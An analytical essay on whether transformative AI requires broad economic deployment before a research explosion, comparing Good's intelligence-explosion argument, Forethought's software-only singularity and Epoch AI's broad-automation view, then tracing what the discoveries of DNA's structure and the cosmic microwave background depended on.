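# Does transformative AI need broad economic deployment before a research explosion?

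## What the claim says, who makes it and what it would rule out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people who expect it also expect a research explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing speed-up of research and development once AI does most of the work. They disagree about what condition the rest of the economy must be in before the explosion can start.

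One possibility is a self-contained takeoff, a research explosion that runs inside AI companies with little change beforehand in the rest of the economy. An AI company builds systems that can do the work of its own researchers and runs many copies of them in a data centre to improve AI. The better systems that result improve AI further. Shops, hospitals and factories still look much the same, and new medicines, machines and weapons come out of the data centre later.

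In the other picture, firms first put AI to work in accounting, haulage, mining, building and chip-making. Output grows, and the larger economy supplies the instruments, materials and customers that new science needs, so research speeds up. On this view, broad deployment has to come before the research explosion, meaning AI must be in productive use across most industries and not only in AI companies and laboratories.

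The order of events matters to anyone who has to prepare for them. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, warns that dangerous capabilities could emerge very suddenly, on chips that companies already own, before laws and safeguards are ready. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, forecasts something close to the opposite. In that forecast, waves of automation disrupt labour markets well before AI transforms science, and public opinion about AI has shifted profoundly by the time that transformation begins.

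### From Good's machine to the software loop

The self-contained picture dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good (1959), who reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably then be possible at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. Its builders would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant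 far faster than any science ever had, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". He guessed the date would be 1978.

So Good's explosion covered all of science from the start. He went from the design of the successor to advances in medicine without saying who would build the larger machine, from what parts, or who would run the clinical trials. In a bracketed note beneath the chapter, an associate editor of the volume suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems, because they can get clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but the note contains an early version of a serious objection, that some problems may be solvable by contact with the world and not by thought.

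Three years later, Good (1965) gave the version that people usually quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected such machines to design all later ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.

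Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine doesn't establish how much better the new one would be, or how much more work the next improvement would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's paragraph as a problem about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much intelligence a mind gains from the thinking it does to improve itself. Current versions of the idea are mostly attempts to quantify this.

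Forethought gives one of the fullest accounts of the argument. It starts from AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Shortly after the first such system appears, its owner could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These researchers look for better software. Software here means almost everything except the chips, including the model's structure, the training method, the data, and the programs that let the model use tools or work in stages. Better software makes each automated researcher more capable and lets the company run more of them on the same machines. Patel, a podcast host who put the argument to two of its critics, added that experiments would also need less computing power, so the company could try more ideas without buying more hardware.

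If that loop keeps gaining speed, the result is a software-only singularity, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought thinks the first systems that can fully automate AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months. It assumes a fixed stock only to isolate the effect of software. It expects companies to keep adding chips, which would make an explosion even more likely.

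Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort and the supply of experimental compute. Researchers find the easy improvements early, so later ones take more work. The returns to research effort, usually written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If research needed only effort, each round of improvement would come faster than the last with r above 1, while progress would slow with r below 1, even with AI doing the work. But AI research also needs experimental compute, the chips and running time that researchers use to test their ideas. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of experiments can grow only as fast as the compute needed for each one falls, and a full training run can take months. Forethought regards both limits as real obstacles but sees plausible ways around them.

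Its argument is about how fast AI software could improve. How quickly better AI would then lead to a fusion reactor or a cancer drug is a separate question. Good gave it only a sentence, and much of the resistance to his idea is about this question.

### The case for upgrading the whole economy

In *Questions about the Future of AI*, a list of open problems from around March 2025, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that a superintelligent system would rapidly invent superweapons and fusion-powered space probes. He wrote that past discoveries did not happen that way, and gave the examples of the structure of DNA and the cosmic microwave background, which both relied on techniques from elsewhere. He suggested that technology advances only when every part of the economy is upgraded, which would mean that broad deployment comes before any research explosion.

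Patel thanked Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, among others, for the conversations behind his list. They ran Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work and in which Patel has invested. The founders of a firm that plans to automate ordinary jobs have a reason to think those jobs matter most, just as the head of a research laboratory has a reason to think research does, but neither interest shows that the argument is wrong.

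In their interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase drastically, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, people moved into cities, and these changes may have sped up growth as much as horsepower did. By this analogy, very capable AI would be one of many changes contributing to faster growth.

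The steam engine comparison works well against anyone who explains a whole transformation by its most visible input. It is weaker against Good's argument, which depends entirely on a machine that can design its successor, something no steam engine could do.

Besiroglu also listed what acceleration needs besides good reasoning: complementary innovations in other industries, upgraded supply chains, demand for the new products, and growth across the whole economy. He explained how each of these feeds research. A richer economy can afford to employ an Einstein as a researcher instead of a patent clerk. A larger one has enough customers to repay the fixed cost of inventing a semiconductor, and suppliers who can deliver the germanium crystals the inventor needs. It also has more people to run experiments and more places where someone might stumble on a discovery. Economists use the term "general-purpose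 technology" for a technology that works through an economy in this way, such as steam or electricity. Many industries use it, and it prompts further inventions in each.

The list rests on the idea of complementary inputs, which are each of little use without more of the other, so the scarcer one limits output. Erdil gave the example of an army with excellent generals but only a hundred soldiers, which will not get far even with better generals. By contrast, an aircraft builder who runs short of aluminium can use a worse metal and accept that the aircraft will burn more fuel. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is below 1, the scarce input caps output however much of the other is added, while at 1 or above there is no such cap. Much of the dispute is over whether automated researchers need more laboratories, chips and factories, as generals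 need soldiers, or can substitute for them, as one metal can for another.

Patel asked whether better management would get anyone to a Dyson sphere, an imagined structure that would surround a star to collect its energy. Erdil replied that neither scaling up labour and capital nor scaling up total factor productivity would be enough, and that "you need to scale everything at once". Total factor productivity is the output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. It includes gains from new technology and better management. Capital deepening, by contrast, means more machines, buildings and equipment per worker. Besiroglu then distinguished what is necessary from what is important. Producing food is necessary for building a Dyson sphere, he said, but nobody would say it is what gets you there. He called both research and a larger economy necessary but insufficient.

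Patel objected that today's world differs from that of 1750 because of its inventions, and asked why AI would not simply invent what people would otherwise have invented by 2050. Besiroglu replied that invention does not simply come before production. Nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel. Manufacturers got there by making panels, finding out what went wrong and making better ones. This is learning by doing, in which productivity gains come from producing and using a thing rather than from formal research. If a large share of progress comes this way, a data centre full of researchers who produce nothing will miss it.

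Patel illustrates missing complements with a steam engine in a hamlet in 1500. The villagers would do nothing with it because they have no machinery for it to drive. In Patel's phrase, the hamlet has no steam-engine-shaped holes. He suspected that the world had few holes shaped like a language model either.

The hamlet illustrates complementarity, but Patel used it to ask how much the AI systems of March 2025 would change if progress stopped there. A village that receives one engine and no engineers models that situation fairly well, but it is a poor model of a research explosion, in which the AI systems could start building the missing machinery themselves. Elsewhere on the same list, Patel tells a story about steam that points the other way. The first engines, Newcomen's, were so inefficient that they made sense only at English coal mines, where fuel was plentiful. Britain improved them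 there, in one industry, until they were worth using elsewhere. The question is largely whether AI research can likewise be an early use that improves AI before it is widely deployed.

### Four different claims

In the interview, Patel pressed his guests on what counts as upgrading the whole economy. He asked them to suppose that AI companies, once they have the intelligence, go to an empty desert and build a city of robot factories like Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing center, with biology and chemistry laboratories attached. McDonald's and Home Depot carry on as before. He asked whether that would count.

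Erdil conceded that the desert city was much more plausible than a software-only singularity. He said a self-reinforcing loop could in principle be much smaller than the entire world, though probably not as small as one city, because the semiconductor industry draws so many inputs from so many places. But he distinguished the smallest build-out that could work from the most efficient one, and he saw little reason for anyone to choose the smallest, because existing supply chains and markets are there to use and wide deployment brings in data that a closed city would lack.

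They are, and two more questions usually travel with them. "Broad deployment comes first" can mean any of the following:

- Necessity: no research explosion can happen until AI is in productive use across most industries.
- Efficiency: a narrow route exists, but the route through broad deployment costs less for what it achieves.
- Value: AI that does ordinary work yields more economic value than AI that does research.
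- Order: for whatever reason, broad deployment will in fact come first.

An example helps distinguish them. Erdil noted that when Edison had a working lamp, around 1880, American homes had no electricity, so Edison also had to build power plants and lines. In an imagined town of that time whose hospital needs electric light, wiring the whole town stands for broad deployment, and lighting the hospital stands for the research explosion.

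Suppose nobody makes small generators, so the hospital must wait for a town power station. Necessity is then true, but efficiency is false because there is no narrow route to compare. The hospital's light could still be worth more than lighting every shop window in town, in which case value is false. If the town never raises the money for the station, order is also false, because neither the hospital nor the rest of the town ever gets power.

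Now suppose the hospital could install a generator, at five times the price of a connection to the town's lines. Efficiency is then true and necessity is false. If the hospital's light is still worth the most, and the trustees are in a hurry and buy the generator anyway, value and order are also false. Value is the only true claim if the generator is cheap and the shops are very profitable, but the hospital has light a year before the more lucrative work of wiring the town starts. Order is the only true claim if the generator is cheap and the hospital's light is worth more than the shops', but the trustees quarrel for ten years while the council wires the streets.

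The people in this debate move between the four versions of the claim. Patel's sentence about upgrading the whole economy sounds like necessity, but he posed it as a question and immediately added that transformative AI "might still happen super fast". He doubted that AI would go straight to molecular-scale machines or Dyson spheres and skip all the boring improvements in seemingly unrelated fields. Besiroglu also used the language of necessity, saying that you need the supply chains and the growing economy. But when Patel asked him how likely a software-only singularity would be if artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, arrived in 2027, he said "Quite high". Such an early arrival would mean that software had achieved a great deal with little hardware. His answer is incompatible with strict necessity. Judging by the desert exchange, Erdil holds the efficiency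 version.

Epoch AI argues that most of AI's value will come from broad automation rather than research, and that broad automation will come first. It presents its essay as a reply to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who all single out science as the place where AI will do the most good. That view alone does not commit them to a self-contained takeoff, since one can think research is the best use of AI and still expect offices to adopt it first. On value, Epoch AI argues that the economy pays far more for ordinary labour than for research, and that formal research accounts for a modest part of growth. In a conversation with Erdil, recorded when both worked at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett added that even if biological research brings society enormous unpaid benefits, an AI company would not collect them, so it would not give most of its computing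 to biology. Erdil said that mathematics is one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks, and that automating it would not suddenly produce exotic technologies.

Epoch AI argues that a broad range of routine work will be automated before research is fully automated, because research requires many different skills. It took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American occupational survey and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only 6 of them, and for only one of the five most important. The rest require manual dexterity, specialised equipment, long projects and coordination with colleagues. Epoch AI reasons that an AI that could do all of these tasks could do most other jobs too.

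The choice of occupation is the weak point. Medical scientists handle tissue and toxins, whereas a researcher at an AI company works mostly at a keyboard, and a self-contained takeoff requires automating only the AI researcher's job. Epoch AI looked at twelve research occupations in all, but it used a language model, GPT-4.5, to sort the tasks. For AI research, it relies on a different argument, that a shortage of experimental compute would hold back the automated researchers. Even then, it calls a software-only singularity unlikely by default and says the evidence is too poor to rule one out.

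Of the four claims, only necessity implies that a self-contained takeoff is impossible. Efficiency still allows one if a company or government is willing to pay extra for speed or secrecy. Value also allows one, because a technology can earn most of its money in one area and have its most drastic effects in another. Order, if true, means by definition that a self-contained takeoff won't happen. But it is a forecast and doesn't identify anything that would prevent one, so a single laboratory that took that route could prove it wrong.

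A claim that broad deployment is necessary also has to specify what it is necessary for. Patel told his guests how the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had answered a similar point, that building an iPhone in the year 1000 may well require most of the technologies developed in between. Kokotajlo was willing to grant that, and to give up on nanobots. He cared about human control, which he thought depended on when AI systems and their robots hold more physical power than people do. On this reply, broad deployment could be necessary for the exotic technologies but not for the event that worries him most. The same distinction applies to an earlier step, the acceleration of AI research. That research might speed up on its own inside a few companies while progress in biology and materials science still depends on new factories, and a defender of the self-contained picture would still consider their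 view correct.

People can accept this claim and still be optimistic about AI. Erdil and Besiroglu expect economic growth to become explosive eventually, with rates above 30 per cent a year under discussion, although Erdil put the full automation of remote work at around 2045 and Besiroglu only somewhat earlier. "Broad" refers to how many industries use AI, so a few countries could reach broad deployment long before the rest. Erdil thought that the fastest growth might begin on a small part of the earth's surface, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and stop at the borders between regulators' jurisdictions.

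### What to ask of the evidence

Seven questions bear on the dispute, and they bear on different claims.

1. When a discovery leaned on tools from other fields, did it need the whole economy to advance, or a handful of instruments that a determined sponsor could have paid for? Only a dependence on the whole economy supports necessity.
2. How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and what held them up? If broad deployment has to come first, its duration is the waiting time for the research explosion, unless AI can remove the causes of delay.
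3. Has a concentrated project, or reasoning alone, ever run well ahead of the surrounding industry? One clear case breaks necessity in its strict form. It takes many to show that narrow routes are common.
4. How much economic growth comes from formal research? The answer tests value, and it affects order through what companies find profitable. It cannot show that a narrow route is closed.
5. On a fixed stock of chips, is r above 1, and how soon does experimental compute become the scarce input? This is the most direct test of necessity where AI research itself is concerned.
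6. If AI companies do need more chips, fresh data and paying customers, how much of the economy does that bring in? A long supply chain and a group of rich investors still fall short of most industries.
7. What did each side predict, and by late 2026 which has gone further, AI at work on AI research or AI at work in everything else? Order stands or falls here, and a lead for either side can still reverse.

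## Tracing what a discovery depended on: the structure of DNA and the cosmic microwave background

In his argument for upgrading the whole economy, Patel named a technique behind each of his two examples. He wrote that nobody could have discovered the structure of DNA without X-ray crystallography, a method of working out how atoms are arranged from how they scatter X-rays. He also wrote that nobody figured out there had been a Big Bang until astronomers saw the cosmic microwave background, using radio techniques that engineers first developed for communications during the Second World War.

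Patel picked these examples himself, so they can't show how discoveries usually happen, but they do make his claim specific enough to check. We can check it by listing everything the discoverers used, including instruments, materials, data and theory, then dating each item and finding out who paid for it and why. The latest date on the list is the earliest anyone could have made the discovery. Until that date researchers were waiting for instruments, and any delay afterward was a wait for the insight to put everything together.

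If a discovery waited a long time for an insight, that supports the view that automated researchers could speed up science by thinking. A long wait for instruments weakens that view, but it supports Patel's argument only if the instruments came out of the wider economy and no single sponsor could have ordered them.

The list of things a discovery depended on has no natural end. An X-ray tube needs glass, a vacuum pump and electric current, the pump needs machined metal, and if we trace far enough, every discovery depends on farming. A sensible rule is to leave out whatever already existed when somebody first had a reason to look. An AI company starting today inherits all of that, so the items that matter are those people still had to create.

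### Reading a helix from an X-ray photograph

X-rays have wavelengths close to the distances between atoms. When a beam passes through a material whose atoms repeat at regular intervals, the scattered waves reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. A film behind the sample records a spot wherever they reinforce. For layers of atoms a distance d apart, this happens when

nλ = 2d sin θ

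where λ is the wavelength, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. The beam comes out at an angle of 2θ from its original direction. Small distances in the material therefore produce spots far from the centre of the film, and large distances produce spots close to it. With X-rays of 0.154 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a spacing of 0.34 nanometres turns the beam by about 26 degrees. A spacing ten times larger turns it by only 2.6 degrees.

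A helix seen from the side looks like a zigzag, because its near side slants one way and its far side the other. Each set of parallel strokes scatters X-rays at right angles to itself, so the two sets produce an X on the film. The spots in the arms of the X lie on evenly spaced horizontal lines, whose spacing gives the height of one full turn. If the helix carries units at regular intervals, like steps on a spiral staircase, a strong mark also appears above and below the centre, at a distance that gives the height of one step. In DNA a turn is 3.4 nanometres high and a step is 0.34, so each turn has ten steps.

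The pattern also contains evidence of a second strand. If two identical strands are offset vertically by some fraction of a turn, their waves on the nth line are out of step by n times that fraction of a cycle. With an offset of three-eighths of a turn, the waves on the fourth line are one and a half cycles apart, so they cancel and the fourth line is missing.

The film records the brightness of the waves but not how they lined up when they arrived, so nobody could calculate the structure backwards from a photograph. Somebody had to propose a model, work out the pattern it would produce and compare that pattern with the photograph. Once there is a photograph, better reasoning helps a great deal with this work.

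By the commonly given dates, the key photograph of DNA came about forty years after the X-ray methods it relied on and less than a year before the structure was published. Max von Laue discovered in 1912 that crystals diffract X-rays, and William and Lawrence Bragg showed in 1913 how to use this to locate atoms. Photo 51, the famous sharp picture of DNA, came from Rosalind Franklin's work at King's College London in May 1952. James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in April 1953, reasoning largely from other people's measurements.

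Patel is right that the discovery needed the technique, but the technique was already forty years old, and needing it doesn't show that the discovery needed a broad economy. During those forty years, people also had to prepare purer samples, build better X-ray tubes and develop the chemistry that model-builders used to learn what the molecule contained. The DNA case supports Patel's argument only if industries such as textiles, rather than research laboratories, paid for this work for their own reasons, and the dates alone don't show who paid. There was also a long period when few people had much reason to care about the structure of DNA, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain the whole forty-year gap.

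### From telephone static to the Holmdel horn

The participants in the discovery of the cosmic microwave background left a much fuller record. The background is faint radio noise that reaches the earth almost equally from every direction. Its spectrum matches that of an object about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K), and cosmologists explain it as heat left over from the early universe.

In his interview with Besiroglu and Erdil, Patel said the war led people to discover radio communications, which led to radio telescopes. The telescopes picked up the microwave background, which somebody then had to explain. "And then we discovered the Big Bang as a result of World War II," he said. Besiroglu agreed with the general point, saying people give too much credit to individuals such as Einstein and Newton and too little to the equipment and supply chains behind them. In Newton's case, somebody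 had to make the lenses and telescopes that produced the data and led people to ask about motion.

Much of Patel's chain is in the wrong order, because radio and radio astronomy both came before the war. Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) recount in *The exploration of the unknown* that Karl Jansky of Bell Telephone Laboratories discovered radio waves from space in 1933 while looking for the source of interference on transatlantic telephone calls. He traced the waves to the centre of the galaxy. Bell Labs had little interest in pursuing this once he had shown that the interference came from beyond the earth.

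The Big Bang theory also came before the discovery that confirmed it. By 1930, according to *Inflation and the Cosmic Microwave Background*, measurements by Edwin Hubble and others had persuaded many scientists that the universe was expanding, which suggested that it had once been smaller and hotter. The physicist George Gamow, with Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, worked out a hot version of the theory in 1948. Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe that creates matter continuously and has no beginning, mocked the idea in a radio interview around that time and named it the "big bang". When astronomers identified the cosmic microwave background in 1965, they already had an explanation for it and now had a reason to drop Hoyle's alternative.

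The war did affect other parts of radio astronomy. In 1942 J. Stanley Hey was investigating what looked like enemy jamming of British anti-aircraft radar and found that the noise came from the sun. George Southworth, who was developing radar at Bell Labs, independently detected radio noise from the sun a few months later. Military secrecy kept both from publishing. But the war also trained people and improved equipment, and afterward former radar scientists in Britain and Australia found many of the first individual radio sources in the sky.

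The instruments that detected the background mostly came from satellite communications. *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, Wilson's Nobel lecture (1978), describes a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna that A. B. Crawford and his associates at Bell Labs built in 1960 at Holmdel, New Jersey, to receive signals bounced off the Echo satellite. The shape mattered because the ground is warm and gives off radio noise. Radio engineers measure noise by the temperature of a resistor that would produce the same amount. An antenna equally sensitive in all directions would pick up about 150 K from the ground, while the horn picked up less than 0.05 K.

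The other main component was the amplifier. In the late 1950s H. E. D. Scovil and his associates at Bell Labs were building ruby masers, the quietest microwave amplifiers in the world. They cooled them with liquid helium to 4.2 K or below. In 1959 a Bell Labs team connected a maser to a horn antenna to show that a low-noise ground station for satellites was feasible. The system's total noise of 18.5 K was the lowest anyone had achieved, but the team had expected less. Wilson later calculated that it was about 3 K hotter than it should have been.

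Their colleague E. A. Ohm found much the same thing with the Echo receiver in 1961. He measured 3.3 K more than the sum of his estimates for the parts. But the measurement was uncertain by ±2.2 K and the estimates were uncertain too, so he settled on the range where the two overlapped. That was reasonable for an engineer who wanted to know whether the receiver worked. Bell Labs had therefore recorded the cosmic background several years before anyone there had reason to worry about it.

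By 1963 the satellite project no longer needed the horn, and Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson took it over for astronomy. They wanted to measure the absolute brightness of radio sources, and Wilson hoped to detect a faint halo around the galaxy. Radio astronomers normally point the antenna at an object, then at empty sky beside it, and subtract the second reading from the first. This cancels the noise of the equipment, but it also cancels any signal that comes equally from all directions, so it would not work for a halo that surrounds the observer.

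So they needed something of known temperature to compare the sky with. Penzias built a reference source, a microwave absorber in liquid helium at the bottom of a brass tube more than a metre long. Thermometers along the tube let them calculate how much noise its warmer upper part added. Wilson built a switch that connected the maser to either the antenna or the reference. Wilson says communications systems did not have this combination, and it made an excess of 3 K unmistakable. The last item on the list was a measuring device that two astronomers had made for their own purposes, with parts and skills they found at a telephone company.

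### Ruling out everything else

In their first test, they expected to detect nothing from the halo, which would confirm that the system worked. At their wavelength of 7.35 centimetres, the halo should have contributed less than 0.1 K. With the horn pointing straight up, they expected 2.3 K from the atmosphere and about 1 K from the antenna's walls and the ground, but they measured about 7.5 K.

An error in the reference source could not explain this. If they had overlooked some loss in the reference, it would have been warmer than they thought, and so would the antenna. The reference could not have been colder than the liquid helium. Even if it was as cold as the helium, the antenna was at least 2 K hotter, well above the 3.3 K they had predicted.

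Penzias and Wilson's measurements ruled out the atmosphere, the obvious candidate, as the source of the extra 3 K. Some radio astronomers believed it emitted twice as much as the pair had assumed. But an antenna pointed near the horizon receives noise from much more air than one pointed straight up, so atmospheric noise rises predictably as the antenna tilts down. Their readings followed the curve predicted for an atmosphere that contributes 2.2 to 2.4 K overhead.

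They pointed the horn at New York City to look for man-made interference, and found that neither the city nor any other part of the horizon was noticeably brighter than the warm ground. The Milky Way should have contributed about 0.02 K in the darkest parts of the sky, and this amount would have changed as the antenna moved. Individual radio sources had spectra similar to the galaxy's, so the same calculation ruled them out.

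That left the antenna. Penzias and Wilson had calculated 0.9 K of noise from its resistance, but they couldn't calculate the loss in its riveted joints. A pair of pigeons had been living in the horn's narrow throat and had coated the inside with droppings. Removing the birds and their droppings lowered the noise only slightly. For some time, the two men worked on measurements that the problem didn't affect. In the spring of 1965 they cleaned the horn thoroughly, taped over the rivets with aluminium and took the throat apart to inspect it, but none of this made much difference.

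The delay helped rule out two possible sources of the excess. In almost a year, the earth had moved most of the way round the sun, so a source within the solar system would have shifted its position. A high-altitude nuclear explosion in 1962 had also filled the radiation belts around the earth with charged particles, but any noise from those should have faded considerably. The excess had stayed the same. As a last check, they moved a transmitter around on the ground and confirmed that the horn picked up almost nothing from below.

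The published total was 6.7 K, of which the atmosphere contributed 2.3 K and the antenna and the ground contributed 0.9 K. That left 3.5 K, with an uncertainty of 1 K, which was the sum of the largest possible errors from every source.

A comparison with someone else's data then ruled out every type of radio source known at the time. The brightness of those sources increases with at least the square of the wavelength. A Cambridge survey had mapped the northern sky at 74 centimetres, ten times the wavelength that Penzias and Wilson used, so a known type of source that gave 3.5 K at Holmdel should have given at least 350 K on the Cambridge map, but the coldest part of that map was 16 K.

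Most of this work was thinking of possible causes and deciding what each one would look like. An automated researcher might have produced the list in a minute, but it would still have needed someone to clean the horn, and it would have had to wait months to see whether the noise changed with the seasons.

### The group that was looking on purpose

Penzias and Wilson had a measurement but no theory to explain it. They found one because Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke of MIT during a conversation about something else, and Burke remembered hearing of work by P. J. E. Peebles at Princeton. Peebles belonged to Robert Dicke's group. Dicke was thinking about a universe that repeatedly expands and collapses, in which each collapse would have to be hot enough to break heavy elements down into hydrogen for the next cycle. He realised that some of the heat might still be observable.

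Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965), in *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation*, set out this interpretation alongside the Bell Labs result. They reported that two of the group, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson, had already built a radiometer and a receiving horn to look for the radiation at 3 centimetres but had no results yet. The National Science Foundation and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research helped pay for the research.

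Roll and Wilkinson finished their measurement in December 1965 and got 3.0 ± 0.5 K. The letters from Princeton and Bell Labs are dated May of that year, so a small university group with a purpose-built instrument found the background about seven months after Bell Labs reported finding it by accident. The group had the advantage of knowing roughly what value to expect, but they had built the instrument before they knew, and nothing suggests that they would have stopped without the Bell Labs result.

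For the necessity claim, I find no better evidence in the whole case than this measurement, and it points against Patel.

A sponsor who wanted the answer could evidently have gotten it without first building a satellite business. The Princeton group relied on microwave parts that the country could already supply, but it did not have to wait for the country to develop further.

### Evidence that nobody put together

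The first evidence of the background came from visible light and predated the horn, the masers and wartime radar. In the late 1930s and early 1940s, Walter Adams and Theodore Dunham found faint dark lines in starlight where molecules in interstellar gas had absorbed some of the light. One of the molecules was cyanogen, a carbon atom joined to a nitrogen atom. Some of the cyanogen molecules were in their lowest energy state, and others were rotating in the next state up.

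That is odd for a molecule in empty space. Left alone it would settle into the lowest state, so something had to be exciting it. In 1941 Andrew McKellar used Adams's data to calculate how warm the surroundings would have to be. For cyanogen the relation is

N₁/N₀ = 3 e^(−5.45/T)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of molecules in the upper and lower states and T is the temperature in kelvins. A temperature of 2.3 K, which was McKellar's answer, corresponds to about 28 excited molecules for every 100 in the lowest state.

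Astronomers thought they understood the 2.3 K figure. *Discovery of the CMB* recounts that Adams remarked on its "excellent agreement" with theory, since starlight carries about the right total energy. But cyanogen in its lowest state responds to essentially one wavelength, 2.64 millimetres, where starlight would produce a temperature of only about a hundred-millionth of a degree, and nobody noticed the discrepancy. A standard 1950 textbook included the figure with the comment that it had "a very restricted meaning".

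The prediction came seven years after McKellar's calculation. Peebles (2013), in *Discovery of the hot Big Bang*, describes how it came about. Alpher, then Gamow's student, was trying to explain the chemical elements by supposing that the universe began full of neutrons, which combined step by step into heavier nuclei. To produce the right mixture of elements, the density of particles multiplied by the time available had to be about 10¹⁸ seconds per cubic centimetre. In a universe containing only matter, the density would not fall low enough for this until about 10¹¹ seconds, or 3,000 years, after the start. By then there would have been no neutrons left, because half of them decay in roughly 1,000 seconds.

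Alpher saw in his thesis that radiation might be the way out. At a billion degrees, radiation alone would have a density of around 10 grams per cubic centimetre, far more than the matter, so it would control how fast the universe expanded. Gamow worked this into a consistent account later in 1948. Alpher and Herman then asked what had become of the radiation. As space expands, matter thins out and radiation cools, and the two are linked by

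T_now = T_then × (n_now/n_then)^(1/3)

where n is the density of particles. Suppose matter has thinned by a factor of 10²⁴ since nuclei began to form at a billion degrees. The cube root of that is 10⁸, so the radiation should now be at about 10 K. Alpher and Herman's own figure was 5 K.

This reasoning was well ahead of observation, but it also depended on data. Alpher's most important data on how readily nuclei capture neutrons came from a newly declassified document that reported measurements made with a nuclear reactor. This is a better example of a discovery that depended on wartime technology than the one Patel gave.

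Nobody looked for the 5 K radiation. *The Cosmic Microwave Background* points out that Alpher and Herman did not suggest that existing technology could detect it. Colleagues told them that detection would be impossible. They refined their calculations until 1956 but attracted no more interest than before, according to *The Rise of Big Bang Models, from Myth to Theory and Observations* (2007). The estimates also kept changing, and Gamow raised his to 50 K in 1961, which would not have encouraged anyone to connect it with McKellar's 2.3 K.

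Other people came close to the discovery. *Observational Cosmology* describes a 1957 measurement by Shmaonov, who found 4 K in every direction, with an uncertainty of 3 K, but did not connect the result with cosmology. In 1964 the Soviet physicists A. G. Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov worked out that radiation left over from a hot early universe should still exist. They looked for evidence in the right place, Ohm's article on the Echo receiver, but misread it. According to Kellermann and colleagues, a mistranslation led the two physicists to attribute the excess to the atmosphere. They concluded that the universe was close to absolute zero.

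*Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) notes that even the Princeton group did not know that anyone had predicted the temperature before. Gamow's circle had done so, but the Princeton letter cites only a 1948 paper of theirs that assumed a cold Big Bang and a 1953 paper that left out the present temperature.

Of the evidence in both cases, these failures best support high expectations of automated researchers. From 1948 the literature contained a measured temperature with no good explanation and a predicted temperature with no measurement. A reader who knew both, and who checked the starlight explanation at the right wavelength, could have suggested that they were the same thing. Patel has asked why the language models of early 2025, which had memorised so much, had not made connections of this kind. He was assuming that such connections are there to be made, as this one was for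 seventeen years.

Hindsight makes it look easier than it was, though. Peebles (2016), in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967*, describes a false match between a prediction and measurements. Einstein's theory of gravity predicts that light leaving a dense star is shifted towards the red. In the 1920s Adams and another astronomer measured the shift for the companion of Sirius with different telescopes. Both got 21 kilometres per second, against a prediction of 20. Light from Sirius itself had contaminated the measurements, and later work put the observed value at 89 and the predicted one at 83. Someone searching the literature in 1950 for agreement between theory and data would have found this match as well as McKellar's.

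A good guess would not have been a discovery either. Wilson comments that the cyanogen evidence alone is most convincing as an upper limit, because it is easier to imagine something else heating the molecules than something cooling them. People with a good guess in 1948 would have known what to build, but they would still have had to build it.

### How long each discovery waited

How long that would have taken is disputed. In 1946 Dicke and three colleagues described a microwave radiometer and used it to measure radiation from the atmosphere. Their paper also reported that any cosmic background had to be below 20 K. Wilkinson later remarked that Dicke could have detected the background that year with the simple equipment he already had, which would mean that suitable instruments existed before the prediction was made.

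Earlier instruments may not have been able to detect the microwave background. Dicke's published limit was several times too high to reveal 3 K, and fifteen years later the excess measured with Ohm's far quieter receiver was still within the margin of error. But neither man was looking for the background, and both lacked an accurate cold reference. Someone with a reason to build one might have managed it well before 1964. The date when the last instrument was ready therefore depends partly on when somebody wanted it.

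For each discovery, the first wait below runs from the first relevant technique to the last necessary instrument or measurement, and the second runs from then to the discovery. The DNA dates are the commonly given ones.

| Discovery | First technique | Last instrument or measurement | Years waiting for instruments | Years waiting for insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of DNA | X-ray diffraction, 1912 | Photo 51, 1952 | about 40 | about 1 |
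| Microwave background, as it happened | Jansky's radio noise, 1933 | Penzias and Wilson's radiometer, 1964 | about 31 | about 1 |
| Microwave background, if Wilkinson was right | Jansky's radio noise, 1933 | Dicke's radiometer, 1946 | about 13 | about 19 |
| Microwave background, as a conjecture from cyanogen | Optical spectra, already in use | McKellar's temperature, 1941 | none | about 24, the first 7 before any prediction |

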